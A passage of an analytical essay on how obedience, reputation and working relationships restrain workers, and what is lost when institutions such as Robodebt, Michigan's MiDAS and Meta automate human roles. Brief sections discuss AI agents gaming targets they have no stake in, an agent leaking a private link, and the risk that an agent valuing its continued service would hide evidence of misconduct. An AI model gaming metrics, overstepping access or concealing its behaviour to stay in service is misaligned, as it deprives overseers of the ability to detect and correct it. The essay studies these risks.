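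Milgram ran many variations, and the numbers moved a great deal. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum. In the usual version with an audible learner, 25 of 40 did. The following changes bear on the claims desk:

- When two supposed fellow participants refused to go on, only 4 of 40 obeyed fully. When two urged the participant to obey, 29 did, which is only slightly more than usual.
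- When the participant read out the questions and someone else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 continued to the end.
- When the learner was a friend or relative, 3 of 20 obeyed fully.
- When the experimenter left the room after explaining the task, 9 of 40 did.

A manager who sets a target while software rejects the claims is in a position somewhat like that of the person who only read out the questions, and so is a reviewer who approves the software's decisions in batches. Both may find it easier to go along than a handler who has to write the letter herself. Automation may also remove the influence of defiant colleagues, because one handler's refusal can encourage others at the desk to refuse, but not if only one person still works there.

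Modern researchers who repeat Milgram's obedience experiment stop at 150 volts for ethical reasons. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) tested 70 American adults and found obedience only slightly below Milgram's. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, 70% of Burger's participants were willing to go further than 150 volts, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. In Poland, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, told participants at least three times that they could stop and keep their pay. Of those who only examined the learner, 36 of 40 pressed every switch up to 150 volts. Of those who had first taught the learner the material, 31 of 40 did, a difference that could be due to chance. The teachers also needed more prompting from the experimenter, which fits the idea that people hesitate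 more to harm someone they have worked with.

Obedience can be higher still when the shocks are real. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers, tested over several years, disobeyed orders to shock another person.

Critics object to drawing a general law of human nature from Milgram's experiments. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) cites archival research suggesting that he adjusted his procedure until it produced high obedience and then reported the results selectively. This is a good reason to distrust any single obedience rate, but it weakens the comparison between conditions less. The later experiments, in which Milgram was not involved, also found high obedience.

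Embarrassment may partly explain why so many people refused to cheat at dice for a stranger, when most of Milgram's participants did not refuse to hurt one. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of Milgram's conditions in which about 11% of participants continued to the final shock if they could stop without confronting the experimenter, compared with about 55% if they could not. People asked to cheat in the die-roll task could refuse by typing an honest number with nobody watching, whereas a claims handler has to refuse a manager who knows her name and may decide her promotion. I therefore expect less refusal in most offices than in the die-roll task, although no experiment here tested that directly.

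### Do institutions depend on people's cooperation?

Even if people refuse only some of the time, their refusals may matter when an organisation needs many of them to carry out an instruction. Suppose a manager needs ten handlers to reject claims unread, and each independently has a 42% chance of complying. The chance that all ten comply is about 1 in 6,000. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figure could be far higher, but the manager would still have to ask ten people and worry about what each might say afterwards.

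Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and because they need human labour and thought to function. That need gives them a reason to keep people reasonably well off and willing to take part. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A harmful industry that struggles to recruit could use competent AI workers instead, and strikes would be less effective. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Competition would push even reluctant firms and governments to replace people with AI, because those that didn't would fall behind.

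This argument is theoretical, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen a society that does not rely on human participation. The argument also covers much more than refusing orders, since even workers who never disobey have to eat and spend their wages on things they want.

Governments that depended entirely on human officials, soldiers and clerks have still found enough people to seize property, revoke rights and commit genocide. Milgram's obedience experiments make this less surprising. If people cooperate this readily, removing the need for their cooperation may remove little protection, and an AI agent trained to refuse criminal orders might be a stronger restraint than the clerk it replaces. GPT-5.2, for example, would not delete the messages in any of its ten runs.

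Kulveit and colleagues accept this history, but answer that people kept some influence because institutions depended on them, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. An eventual collapse does little for the victims, and I think the historical objection defeats any claim that human participation keeps institutions decent. The suggestion that AI agents could refuse in people's place is weaker, because whoever wants the order carried out may also choose the agent. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, principals could pick an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An employer can select compliant staff too, but replacing a claims desk takes months and leaves former employees who can talk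 about it, while replacing a model that refuses may take an afternoon.

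## When do reputation and working relationships restrain an agent?

An employer who replaces a claims desk has to worry about what the former handlers will tell people, and the handlers worry about what the employer will put in their references. Whether these worries keep a handler honest depends on how much she would lose and how likely anyone is to find out.

Suppose she can earn an extra £200 this month by closing her difficult files unread, and her manager will fire her if he discovers it. She would find other work, so she would not lose her whole salary, only the amount by which this job beats the next best one. Say that is £30 a month, including the value she puts on her colleagues. (All these figures are invented.)

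Call the one-time gain from gaming *g*, the monthly value of the relationship *R* and the chance of discovery *q*. The symbol δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives today to something that is a month away. Next month's £30 is worth Rδ to her now, the following month's is worth Rδ², and so on. Her continuing stake is the sum of these amounts:

Rδ + Rδ² + Rδ³ + … = R × δ/(1 − δ)

If she is honest she keeps all of it. If she games the target she gains g, but loses the stake with probability q. Honesty therefore pays when

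q × R × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g

With δ = 0.95, the fraction δ/(1 − δ) is 19 and her stake is £570. Since £200 is about 35% of £570, honesty pays only if the chance of discovery is at least about 0.35. With δ = 0.80, the fraction falls to 4 and the stake to £120, so she does better by gaming the target even if discovery is certain. If R is zero, the left side is zero whatever the other numbers are, so any gain makes gaming the target worthwhile.

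δ reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will end, which Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) note in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* has the same effect as discounting the future. A perfectly patient handler with a 5% chance of leaving each month has a δ of 0.95 and will stay for about 20 months on average. An equally patient temp with a 20% chance of leaving each month has a δ of 0.80 and will stay for about five. The temp therefore has less reason to be careful, even if she is just as decent a person.

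An organisation can shrink this stake without meaning to. If the insurer announces that software will replace the desk in six months, a handler who expects no reference has at most 6 × £30 = £180 left to lose, less than the £200 she could gain. Staff's concern for their jobs may therefore be a poor safeguard in the months before an automation project goes live, when the insurer is also likely to be collecting their decisions to train the software.

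Slow discovery weakens the restraint too. If complaints take an extra year to reach her manager, then at δ = 0.95 her £570 stake is worth only about £308 today, and the chance of discovery has to be 0.65 rather than 0.35 to restrain her. A reputation that follows her strengthens the restraint. If other insurers would hear why she left, her monthly loss might be £60 instead of £30, and a chance of about 0.18 would be enough.

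Colleagues affect both what an agent stands to lose from misconduct and how likely she is to be caught. If a surveyor learns that a claims handler rejects claims without reading his reports, he may stop doing her favours on Saturdays. He also sees things on her files that her manager doesn't, so her conduct is more likely to be discovered. But if he depends on her for work, he may keep quiet.

The condition applies to an agent whom nothing else restrains. Conscience can keep people honest even when they would gain more by cheating, as it seems to have done for many of the anonymous agents in the die-roll task. The stake matters most for people whose conscience fails to keep them honest, whether always or only sometimes.

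### When the stake rewards gaming

A handler's fear of losing her job restrains only the things her employer fires people for. So far the insurer has fired her for gaming the target. Suppose it also fires handlers who miss the target, and an honest handler has a chance *m* of missing it badly enough this month. Honesty now pays only when

(q − m) × stake ≥ g

If an employee's job is worth £570 to her, she could lose it either by being caught gaming a target or by missing the target honestly. With a 10% chance of being caught and a 30% chance of missing, her expected loss is £57 if she games the target and £171 if she is honest. Gaming leaves her £114 better off even if it earns her no bonus, and doubling the value of her job doubles that advantage to £228. Employees with the most to lose, such as those with a mortgage and few other prospects, therefore have the most reason to cheat, although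 they would be the most careful people on a well-run desk.

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, set its branch staff demanding goals for selling extra accounts and cards to existing customers. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and two other authorities imposed penalties totalling $185 million because staff had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank's analysis identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that may have been unauthorised. In a 2020 settlement with the US Department of Justice, the bank admitted that pressure to meet unrealistic goals had led thousands of employees to provide accounts or products under false pretences or without consent.

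These employees had jobs to lose, managers who knew them and customers they met in person. The bank caught some of them, and said in 2016 that it had fired about 5,300 people over roughly five years for improper sales, yet the practice continued. Many former staff said they had feared for their jobs if they missed their goals. Their accounts fit a workplace in which an honest employee could easily be at greater risk of dismissal than a dishonest one, though they do not prove that fear of dismissal influenced staff more than bonuses or habit did.

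In other cases the employee made the gain and the employer bore most of the loss. Baker and colleagues describe three companies:

- H.J. Heinz, the food company, paid its division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services they had not yet received.
- Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports, paid its salespeople commission only when a customer bought a larger subscription than last year's. Customers' lawsuits accused them of overstating past usage to sell bigger subscriptions.
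- Sears paid mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profit on repairs. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary work, and Californian officials prepared to close the business across the state.

Baker and colleagues think the damage to the valuable reputations of Dun & Bradstreet and Sears was plausibly much larger than the short-run profit. But a Sears mechanic working on commission bore hardly any of that damage himself. Similarly, concern for an insurer's reputation may restrain its board but have little effect on the person handling a claim.

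### Paying for work that a measure misses

One remedy is to base part of a handler's pay on what her supervisor thinks of her work. Investment banks do this even for traders, whose results they can measure every day. A supervisor can reward the handler who spent three weeks on a collapsed roof and closed nothing else. However, no court could verify that the work was careful, so the insurer could call it poor and keep the money. The handler has to trust the insurer to pay, and whether it does depends on how much it continues to benefit from having staff who believe its promises.

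Baker and colleagues modelled this problem in a 1994 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. In each period a worker chooses an effort level *a*, which is also the probability that she produces something worth 1 to the firm. The firm has a formal measure that registers a success with probability μa. The number μ averages 1 but varies from period to period, and only the worker knows it before she chooses her effort. When μ is close to zero, good work barely moves the measure, as with the collapsed roof. When μ is well above 1, a little effort moves the measure a lot, as with the stack of quick rejections.

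The firm pays a formal bonus β when the measure registers a success, and a subjective bonus *b* when the supervisor judges that the worker really produced something. If effort costs her γa², where γ sets how costly it is, she chooses

a = (b + μβ)/2γ

The best effort for the firm and worker together is 1/2γ, whatever the value of μ, and the subjective bonus can produce it. The formal bonus makes her work too hard on days when the measure is easy to raise and too little on days when it is not. If *v* is the variance of μ, a firm that uses only the formal measure does best with β = 1/(1 + v), so the bonus should be weaker when the measure is more distorted.

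A firm that uses both bonuses will keep its promise only if

V(b, β) − V(β*) ≥ rb

Here V(b, β) is the firm's profit per period while workers trust it, and V(β*) is the profit it could still make from the best formal bonus alone after they stop trusting it. Dividing both sides by the firm's discount rate, r, gives a condition of the same form as the handler's. Discovery is certain this time, because a worker always notices when she has not received her bonus.

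Because of this condition, a better formal measure forces the firm to offer smaller subjective bonuses. The better measure raises V(β*), which leaves the firm better off after breaking a promise. Workers can foresee this, so they stop believing in large bonuses. The figures below come from putting one set of the paper's illustrative values (γ = 3, r = 8% and an outside wage of 0.02) into its formulas.

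| Distortion of the formal measure (v) | Subjective bonus | Formal bonus | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | none | 0.53 | 0.024 |
| 0.15 | none | 0.87 | 0.052 |

When the distortion falls from 2 to 0.9, profit falls by more than half. The measure is now good enough that the informal agreement breaks down, but still too distorted to replace it. Profit returns to its original level only when the distortion has fallen to about 0.15, and few measures of something like careful claims handling are likely to be that good.

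Baker and colleagues find that a better formal measure can also support a larger subjective bonus when the firm could not survive on that measure alone. Such a firm would have to close if it broke its promise to pay the subjective bonus, and a better measure raises the value of the relationship it would lose. For some values in their model, the two bonuses work together even though neither is workable alone.

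Their best example is Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment. Its workers earned about half their pay from a piece rate for each item they produced and the other half from a year-end bonus, which depended on a supervisor's rating of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. The bonuses took about half of the company's profit before tax and bonuses, so the company had an obvious reason not to pay them. But workers were more than twice as productive as the industry average, partly because of the piece rate, and cheating them would have put that productivity at risk.

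As IBM's prospects worsened in the early 1990s, the company pressed staff to take supposedly voluntary early retirement and abandoned its policy of lifetime employment. Employees doubted its assurances, and it began to judge each business unit on published figures for revenue and profit. Baker and colleagues interpret this as consistent with their model, in which formal measures take over as the future relationship loses value.

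Baker and colleagues offer these cases as consistent with their model, not as tests of it. They chose the cases themselves, and nobody measured the distortion in Lincoln Electric's piece rate. The model also assumes that workers care only about money and effort, but a real handler may resent a broken promise, or work carefully without a bonus. The mechanism therefore matters more than the table's precise figures, and it seems plausible wherever managers promise to take account of things they cannot prove.

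The effect of adding a metric can depend on how well an insurer would manage if its staff stopped trusting it. If the insurer could still run the desk tolerably well on the numbers, a new and fairly good quality score may weaken its reason to honour the supervisor's judgement. If it would struggle because half the work consists of difficult claims that no score captures, the same score may do no harm and could help. Automation tends to move organisations towards the first situation, because an organisation that can run most of a process on software depends less on the goodwill of its remaining staff.

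Supervisors can also use judgement to correct a number instead of adding a separate bonus. In another version of the model, the supervisor learns afterwards how easy the measure was to move and adjusts the reward, paying more for a success that was hard to register and less for an easy one. This removes the distortion entirely if the firm is patient enough to keep its word. The firm is most tempted to break its word when the measure was hardest to move, because those cases call for the largest discretionary payments. On the claims desk, the handlers of the most difficult files therefore have to trust the insurer most.

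### Closing the trading floor

The closure of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) trading floor provides some evidence of how much a real organisation loses when people stop working side by side. A model can show that trust is valuable, but not the size of this loss. The NYSE closed the floor on 23 March 2020, after two people there tested positive for COVID-19, and continued trading electronically. It was the only one of 13 registered American exchanges that still used human floor traders, according to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023).

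Two groups worked there. Floor brokers handled orders for clients, and firms called designated market makers had a duty to keep offering to buy and sell the stocks assigned to them. Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared NYSE stocks before and after the closure with stocks on Nasdaq, a rival exchange that was already fully electronic. Markets everywhere were in turmoil that month, so comparing NYSE stocks only with their own past could not have isolated the effect of the closure. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change on Nasdaq from the change on the NYSE. If trading costs had risen by 10% on the NYSE and 7% on Nasdaq, the estimated effect of the closure would be three percentage points.

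After the floor closed, spreads widened on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq. A spread is the gap between the price at which investors can buy a share and the lower price at which they can sell it, so a wider spread makes trading more expensive. Pricing errors, temporary differences between a share's price and its estimated underlying value, rose by 2–6%. Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* reports that an earlier version of the study found the strongest effects around the opening and closing auctions, when trading is most complicated.

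The exchange brought people back in stages. NYSE (2020) announced that floor brokers could return on 26 May, while market makers continued to work remotely. About 80 brokers, a quarter of the total, came back, according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*. Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020) explains that some market makers returned on 17 June and could again trade manually, but could not accept spoken bids and offers. Ringgenberg and colleagues used the differences between the two stages to investigate why the floor mattered, and concluded that meeting in person helps people pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

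Roesch's second reason, in the university's account, is that clients can allow a broker some latitude in how to carry out an order. Few clients would give that latitude to a broker they didn't trust, so this part of the benefit may well rest on relational contracts. But the closure didn't end those relationships. While the floor was shut, an exchange representative told Markets Media in *trading loses color* that market makers remained accountable to the companies whose shares they traded. The market makers kept their reputations and legal duties but lost the chance to talk across the floor. The study is therefore better evidence about soft information than about the effect of having something to lose.

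*Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020), a study of the last ten minutes of the trading day, is more critical of the floor. The NYSE ends each day with an auction that sets the closing price. Most traders had to submit their orders by 3:50pm, but floor brokers could add, change or cancel theirs until ten seconds before the 4pm close. The exchange published running estimates of the auction's price and volume, but these excluded floor brokers' orders until 3:55pm. Hu and Murphy found that between 2011 and 2018 the volume published just before 3:55pm was only 58% of the final volume on the NYSE, compared with 98% on Nasdaq.

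When the floor closed, the share already matched by 3:55pm jumped from 56% to 84%, and the published price moved more than a percentage point closer to the final price, relative to Nasdaq. Both changes largely or wholly reversed after the brokers returned. Some of this is almost automatic, because orders that can no longer arrive late appear in the estimates earlier. Stronger evidence comes from the years before the pandemic, when about two-thirds of the price movement in a typical NYSE closing auction disappeared by the next morning, compared with roughly a quarter to a third on Nasdaq. This suggests that the NYSE's closing prices were less accurate. The published version of *Vestigial Tails?* keeps this conclusion and cites the floor closure as evidence of a causal link.

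The two studies conflict over the closing auction, where Ringgenberg and colleagues' earlier draft found floor traders especially useful. They disagree partly because they used different measures. Spreads and pricing errors describe trading during the day, including the minutes around the auction, while Hu and Murphy looked mainly at the auction itself and the information published beforehand. Hu and Murphy accept that floor traders may be valuable in ordinary trading, and suggest that the brokers' privileges may partly subsidise firms that also have to keep spreads narrow during the day. They also estimate that late orders through brokers earned the exchange between $52 million and $101 million in extra fees in 2018, which gives it a financial interest in the matter.

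A broker with special access can serve his own clients well at the expense of investors who have no broker on the trading floor. His clients may trust him completely, but his reputation with them gives him no reason to protect anyone else. Claims handlers and surveyors can treat claimants the way such a broker treats those outside investors.

Both studies measured market quality, but neither counted broken promises or attempts to manipulate prices, so they cannot show whether traders behaved more honestly when they could see one another. They do show that an organisation can lose something useful when it removes people, and that some of what it loses may be a privilege other people were paying for.

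### What an AI agent has to lose

Software that takes over the claims desk does not care about keeping its job or getting a good reference. The operator can reward it during training or switch it off afterwards, but neither makes it care about these things. This makes R zero in the handler's condition, so raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 100% does not deter the software. Discovery still helps the operator, which can then correct the software.

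An agent built without any drive to increase the five-day share also has a g of zero. But if its operator instructs it to maximise the share, or its training rewarded similar scores, it has that drive and no relationship to restrain it.

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes what it is like to work beside such an agent. More than 20 teams at a large technology company added an AI agent called Team Agent to their group chats, shared documents and lists of software faults. It could act without waiting for a request, and its developers had told it to be friendly. The researchers, who work at Google, interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams in June and July 2026. Some of the paper's other authors built the agent, but they had access only to anonymised quotations and final findings from the interviews.

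The agent resembled a colleague in many ways but had few of a colleague's reasons for restraint. It tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering faults. It also gave a team the link to a poster that one member had deliberately kept private because it was unfinished. A new employee might make either mistake once and then feel embarrassed about it. These incidents probably owe more to the agent's poor grasp of unwritten norms than to its lack of a personal stake, and they were not attempts to game the rules. But the consequences fell on its human colleagues, who had to clear up after it or move sensitive conversations about hiring to places where it could not read them.

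One participant, describing the emptiness of Team Agent's friendliness, said that "it can't reject you". The agent also loses nothing if a team rejects it by removing it from the chat, whereas a handler who treats a surveyor badly may get no more favours from him. Qadri and colleagues conclude that the agent lacks the social obligations and accumulated goodwill that a human teammate brings to the role.

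Some participants responded to the agent as a person anyway. After an engineering lead told it to stop talking in a team-wide channel, it sent him a private message asking him to give such feedback privately in future. A colleague who saw the message concluded, "It has a feeling." The danger for an operator is that people trust the agent as they would someone with a reputation to protect. If the surveyor assumes the agent would be ashamed to send a false report, he may check its reports less often, which makes a false one less likely to be discovered just when more depends on discovering it.

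A developer could try to give an agent a stake in its reputation by training it to value being kept in service, or by keeping a record of each agent's conduct and giving more freedom to those with good records. Participants in the Team Agent study liked the idea that an agent should earn its independence gradually. A record of conduct is useful to the operator even if the agent doesn't care about it, because it shows which tasks the agent does well. Making the agent care is riskier, because an agent that wanted to stay in service would have a reason to hide evidence of bad behaviour as well as a reason to behave well.

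An agent with nothing to lose can still behave well, as the models that never deleted the trapped employee's messages did. But their restraint depends on training, and an operator cannot strengthen it by warning them about what they could lose.

The remaining stakes belong to people and organisations. A company that sells a model to thousands of customers loses business if the model becomes known for cheating, although it may never see the target that one insurer has set. The insurer has more direct reasons to be careful. Suppose that closing 1,000 difficult claims unread would save it £200,000 this month, and that its customers' trust and its licence are worth £100,000 a month to it. If it values each month at 0.99 times the month before, it has £9.9 million in future value to lose, and it does better by handling the claims honestly as long as the chance of discovery is above about 2%.

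The manager who sets a company's targets may expect to collect a bonus in December and change jobs in the spring, so the company's later losses may not matter to him. Once an AI agent has replaced the handlers, his may be the only personal stake left in the decision. The operator has to make its losses matter to him, for example by making him the agent's named owner, the identified person who answers for its actions and can stop it. The operator also has to arrange for someone to look for gaming, because the possibility that someone might look will not deter an agent with nothing to lose.

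## What happened where organisations took people out?

Some large operators checked for gaming and error too late or not at all. Two government agencies, the social media company Meta and the carmaker Ford each moved work from people to software. This section describes what those people had contributed that no rule required, what changed when they left, who was harmed, and whether bringing people back helped. None of these organisations ran an experiment, and each changed other things at the same time, so an unlawful rule, bad data, weak software or cost-cutting may account for much of the harm.

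### Robodebt

Australians on welfare benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight. For some years the Department of Human Services compared these reports with the figures employers gave the tax office. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), discrepancies used to trigger manual reviews of selected files.

The Robodebt scheme, which began with pilots in 2015, replaced that review with a calculation. According to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, the department divided a person's yearly income by 26 to get a fortnightly average. If the average did not match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

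Suppose a student claims benefit for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and correctly reports that she earned nothing. She then stops claiming and works for the remaining 13 fortnights at $2,000 a fortnight. The tax office accurately records her income for the year as $26,000. Averaged over the whole year, that is $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 while claiming.

An officer who opened her file might have asked when the job started. The law did not allow the department to raise a debt from an average alone, and asking was one way to comply. Writing in The Conversation, an expert who reported on averaging for the later public inquiry points out that the method assumed stable earnings all year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year.

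The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which began in August 2022, found that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results. In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

Published figures for the number of people affected vary, partly because they measure different things. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. According to The New Daily (2023), the department wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. It could take the money from current benefits or tax refunds, and it sent debt collectors after people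 who did not respond. Some people took out loans or drew on their pensions to pay. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

People inside government had objected before the scheme started. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, told Human Services throughout January and February 2015 that the plan needed a change in the law. On 20 February the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned the law might need to change. But the proposal that later went to cabinet did not disclose that the department intended to use income averaging, and the Commission found the proposal misleading.

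The government kept the scheme going until November 2019, despite years of objections from outside. It was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. It also survived several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

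Robodebt removed judgement from individual files, but that was probably not the main cause of the harm. Officers told to average incomes could have produced the same false debts by hand. Some might have refused, though the obedience experiments give little reason to count on it. But officers would have been slower. When they had to review each file, the department could pursue only as many people as they had time for, and automation removed that limit.

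The civil servants who warned about the law did about as much as anyone could ask of an informal constraint. They had no power to stop the scheme, and their warning did not reach the cabinet intact. Keeping more people like them would have made little difference unless someone had been required to answer their objection before the scheme could proceed.

Returning to manual review did not repair the damage either. A 2019 ruling established that the scheme was unlawful, and in November of that year the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. A $1.2 billion settlement with the victims followed in 2020. The Commission later recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that government publish its business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. A human reviewer would have needed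 permission to reject the average, and publishing the rule would have let outsiders challenge it even if everyone inside went along. The lawyer Raymond Sun's summary of the message in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, "There should have been a human in the loop", is therefore too simple.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan provides better evidence about the effects of removing human review, because the state later checked the computer's results. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The local news organisation Bridge Michigan reports that the system was intended to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review from the claims process. By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

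Fraud usually means that someone lied on purpose, and soft information helps to settle whether they did. A claimant's form may not match his employer's because he hid a month's wages, or because he entered his last pay cheque in the wrong week. An examiner can ring him and judge which happened. She might get it wrong, but she has at least considered whether he meant to deceive.

When the state re-examined some of the cases, it found that MiDAS had been wrong in 93% of them. It had reviewed more than 20,000 computer-decided cases in 2016 and was checking roughly 28,000 others (State of Michigan, 2017). The final results, released in August 2017, covered more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of these and refunded $20.8 million (WKAR, *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*, 2017).

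Ideally one would compare the error rate for cases the computer decided alone with the rate for cases that a person had also handled. The final total mixes them together, but it allows a rough calculation. Suppose that the 62,000 include 20,000 computer-decided cases, of which the state reversed 93%:

- The computer-decided cases account for 18,600 of the 44,000 reversals.
- That leaves 25,400 reversals among the other 42,000 cases.
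- The error rate in those other cases is therefore about 60%.

If a person handled all of the other cases, human involvement was associated with a lower error rate, but 60% of the findings were still wrong. This inference is shaky because it may be wrong to combine the two reviews this way, and some of the remaining cases may have had no meaningful human attention. The agency may also have let the computer decide particular kinds of case by itself, which would mean the two groups differed from the start. Even so, the 60% figure is discouraging for anyone who expects a person's involvement alone to fix a bad accusation.

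The result from appeals looks similar. The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who know they are innocent are presumably more likely to appeal, so this figure alone would exaggerate the error rate. The 93% from the state's own review doesn't depend on who appealed, but it could still be somewhat too high, since the reviewers were under political and press scrutiny and had reason to give claimants the benefit of the doubt.

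The right to appeal did not make up for the missing examiner, because an appeals officer cannot help claimants who do not know they have a case to answer. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give people accused of fraud adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time.

Bad data is a serious rival explanation for MiDAS's errors. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a major fault in importing data into the system. MiDAS often accused people without access to all the information it needed. An examiner working from the same incomplete records might have made many of the same mistakes, but she might also have noticed that half the file was blank, or that nearly all her cases looked like fraud, and asked why. The agency ran the system without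 active human oversight for close to two years, long enough for a software fault to produce tens of thousands of accusations.

MiDAS is therefore the best evidence among these cases for the loss of an informal constraint, the judgement that something about a result is wrong. It provides little evidence about conscience or reputation, because no examiner is known to have refused to sign a false accusation and the automated process did not need anyone's signature.

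The state's reviewers repaired part of the damage by finding the errors once they looked, but only after thousands of claimants had already paid. The state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017 and spent another $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action, according to a later article by Bridge Michigan. After the settlement, it was still preparing to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract. An audit found that a former director had removed the system's fraud controls during the pandemic, so the agency, which had once accused too many people, now risked paying fraudsters. Restoring human review to old cases had not given the agency a reliable way to tell fraudsters from honest claimants.

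### Meta's product reviews

Both benefit systems made decisions about individuals, who could eventually complain. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, automated a check that takes place before the public sees a new feature. Reviewers look for risks to privacy, harm to children and the spread of misleading or toxic content. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), which draws on internal documents, people had carried out almost all of these reviews for years, and Meta planned to automate up to 90% of them.

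The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* reports that the new system assesses risk from questionnaires that product teams complete. Meta replied that it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human oversight for complex ones. Products in the European Union would continue to go through a separate process.

A rule already required some of this work. Ha (2025) notes in *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments* that a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, obliges Meta to review its products for privacy risks. But it is much harder to require reviewers to be curious. Suppose a team describes a new feature as a small change to photo sharing. A human reviewer may remember that a similar change caused trouble two years ago, or ask what happens when the person in the photo is twelve.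 She can also hold up the launch, even if that makes her unpopular.

An automated assessment based on the questionnaire relies only on the team's account of its own product, much as mortgage investors relied only on the lender's account of a borrower. A team can benefit from this without lying if it overlooks a risk that the form doesn't mention. If the same answers also determine which products count as complex, an overlooked risk could keep a product from reaching the remaining human reviewers.

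In TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* (2025), a former Meta executive warns that the automation, which Meta intends to speed up launches, will increase risk. The warning is a plausible prediction. Testing it would require comparing the number of harmful launches before and after the change, and accounting for the fact that faster development may also mean more launches overall.

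Of all these changes, Meta's automation of product review comes closest to deliberately removing an informal constraint, because the reviewers could question a launch that met every written requirement. It also has the weakest evidence of harm. Meta may have lost nothing by automating thousands of trivial reviews, or it may have approved a few features that a reviewer with a good memory would have stopped.

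### Meta's moderators

There is more evidence on content moderation, but it is more contradictory. Moderators decide whether posts and accounts break Meta's rules. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI for this work over the next few years. It would also cut back on outside contractors, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

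Meta promised to put AI first only when it consistently outperformed existing methods in every test. Human experts would still write policies, evaluate the models and take the hardest decisions, including final appeals over disabled accounts. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models had already replaced about half of human moderation requests in 2025. Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content. If those dates are right, much of the replacement happened before the test results that Meta now cites, which come from March 2026 onwards, though Meta may have had earlier tests that satisfied it.

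On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who thought the change had gone badly. Their accounts are relayed in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Staff described "skeleton teams", some half their former size. They said the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

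Meta answered that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers when enforcing its rules, and find 10% more actual violations. Users can appeal decisions they think are wrong. These figures come from Meta's internal tests. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the accounts of these tests do not explain what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered, and that nobody independent has verified the results.

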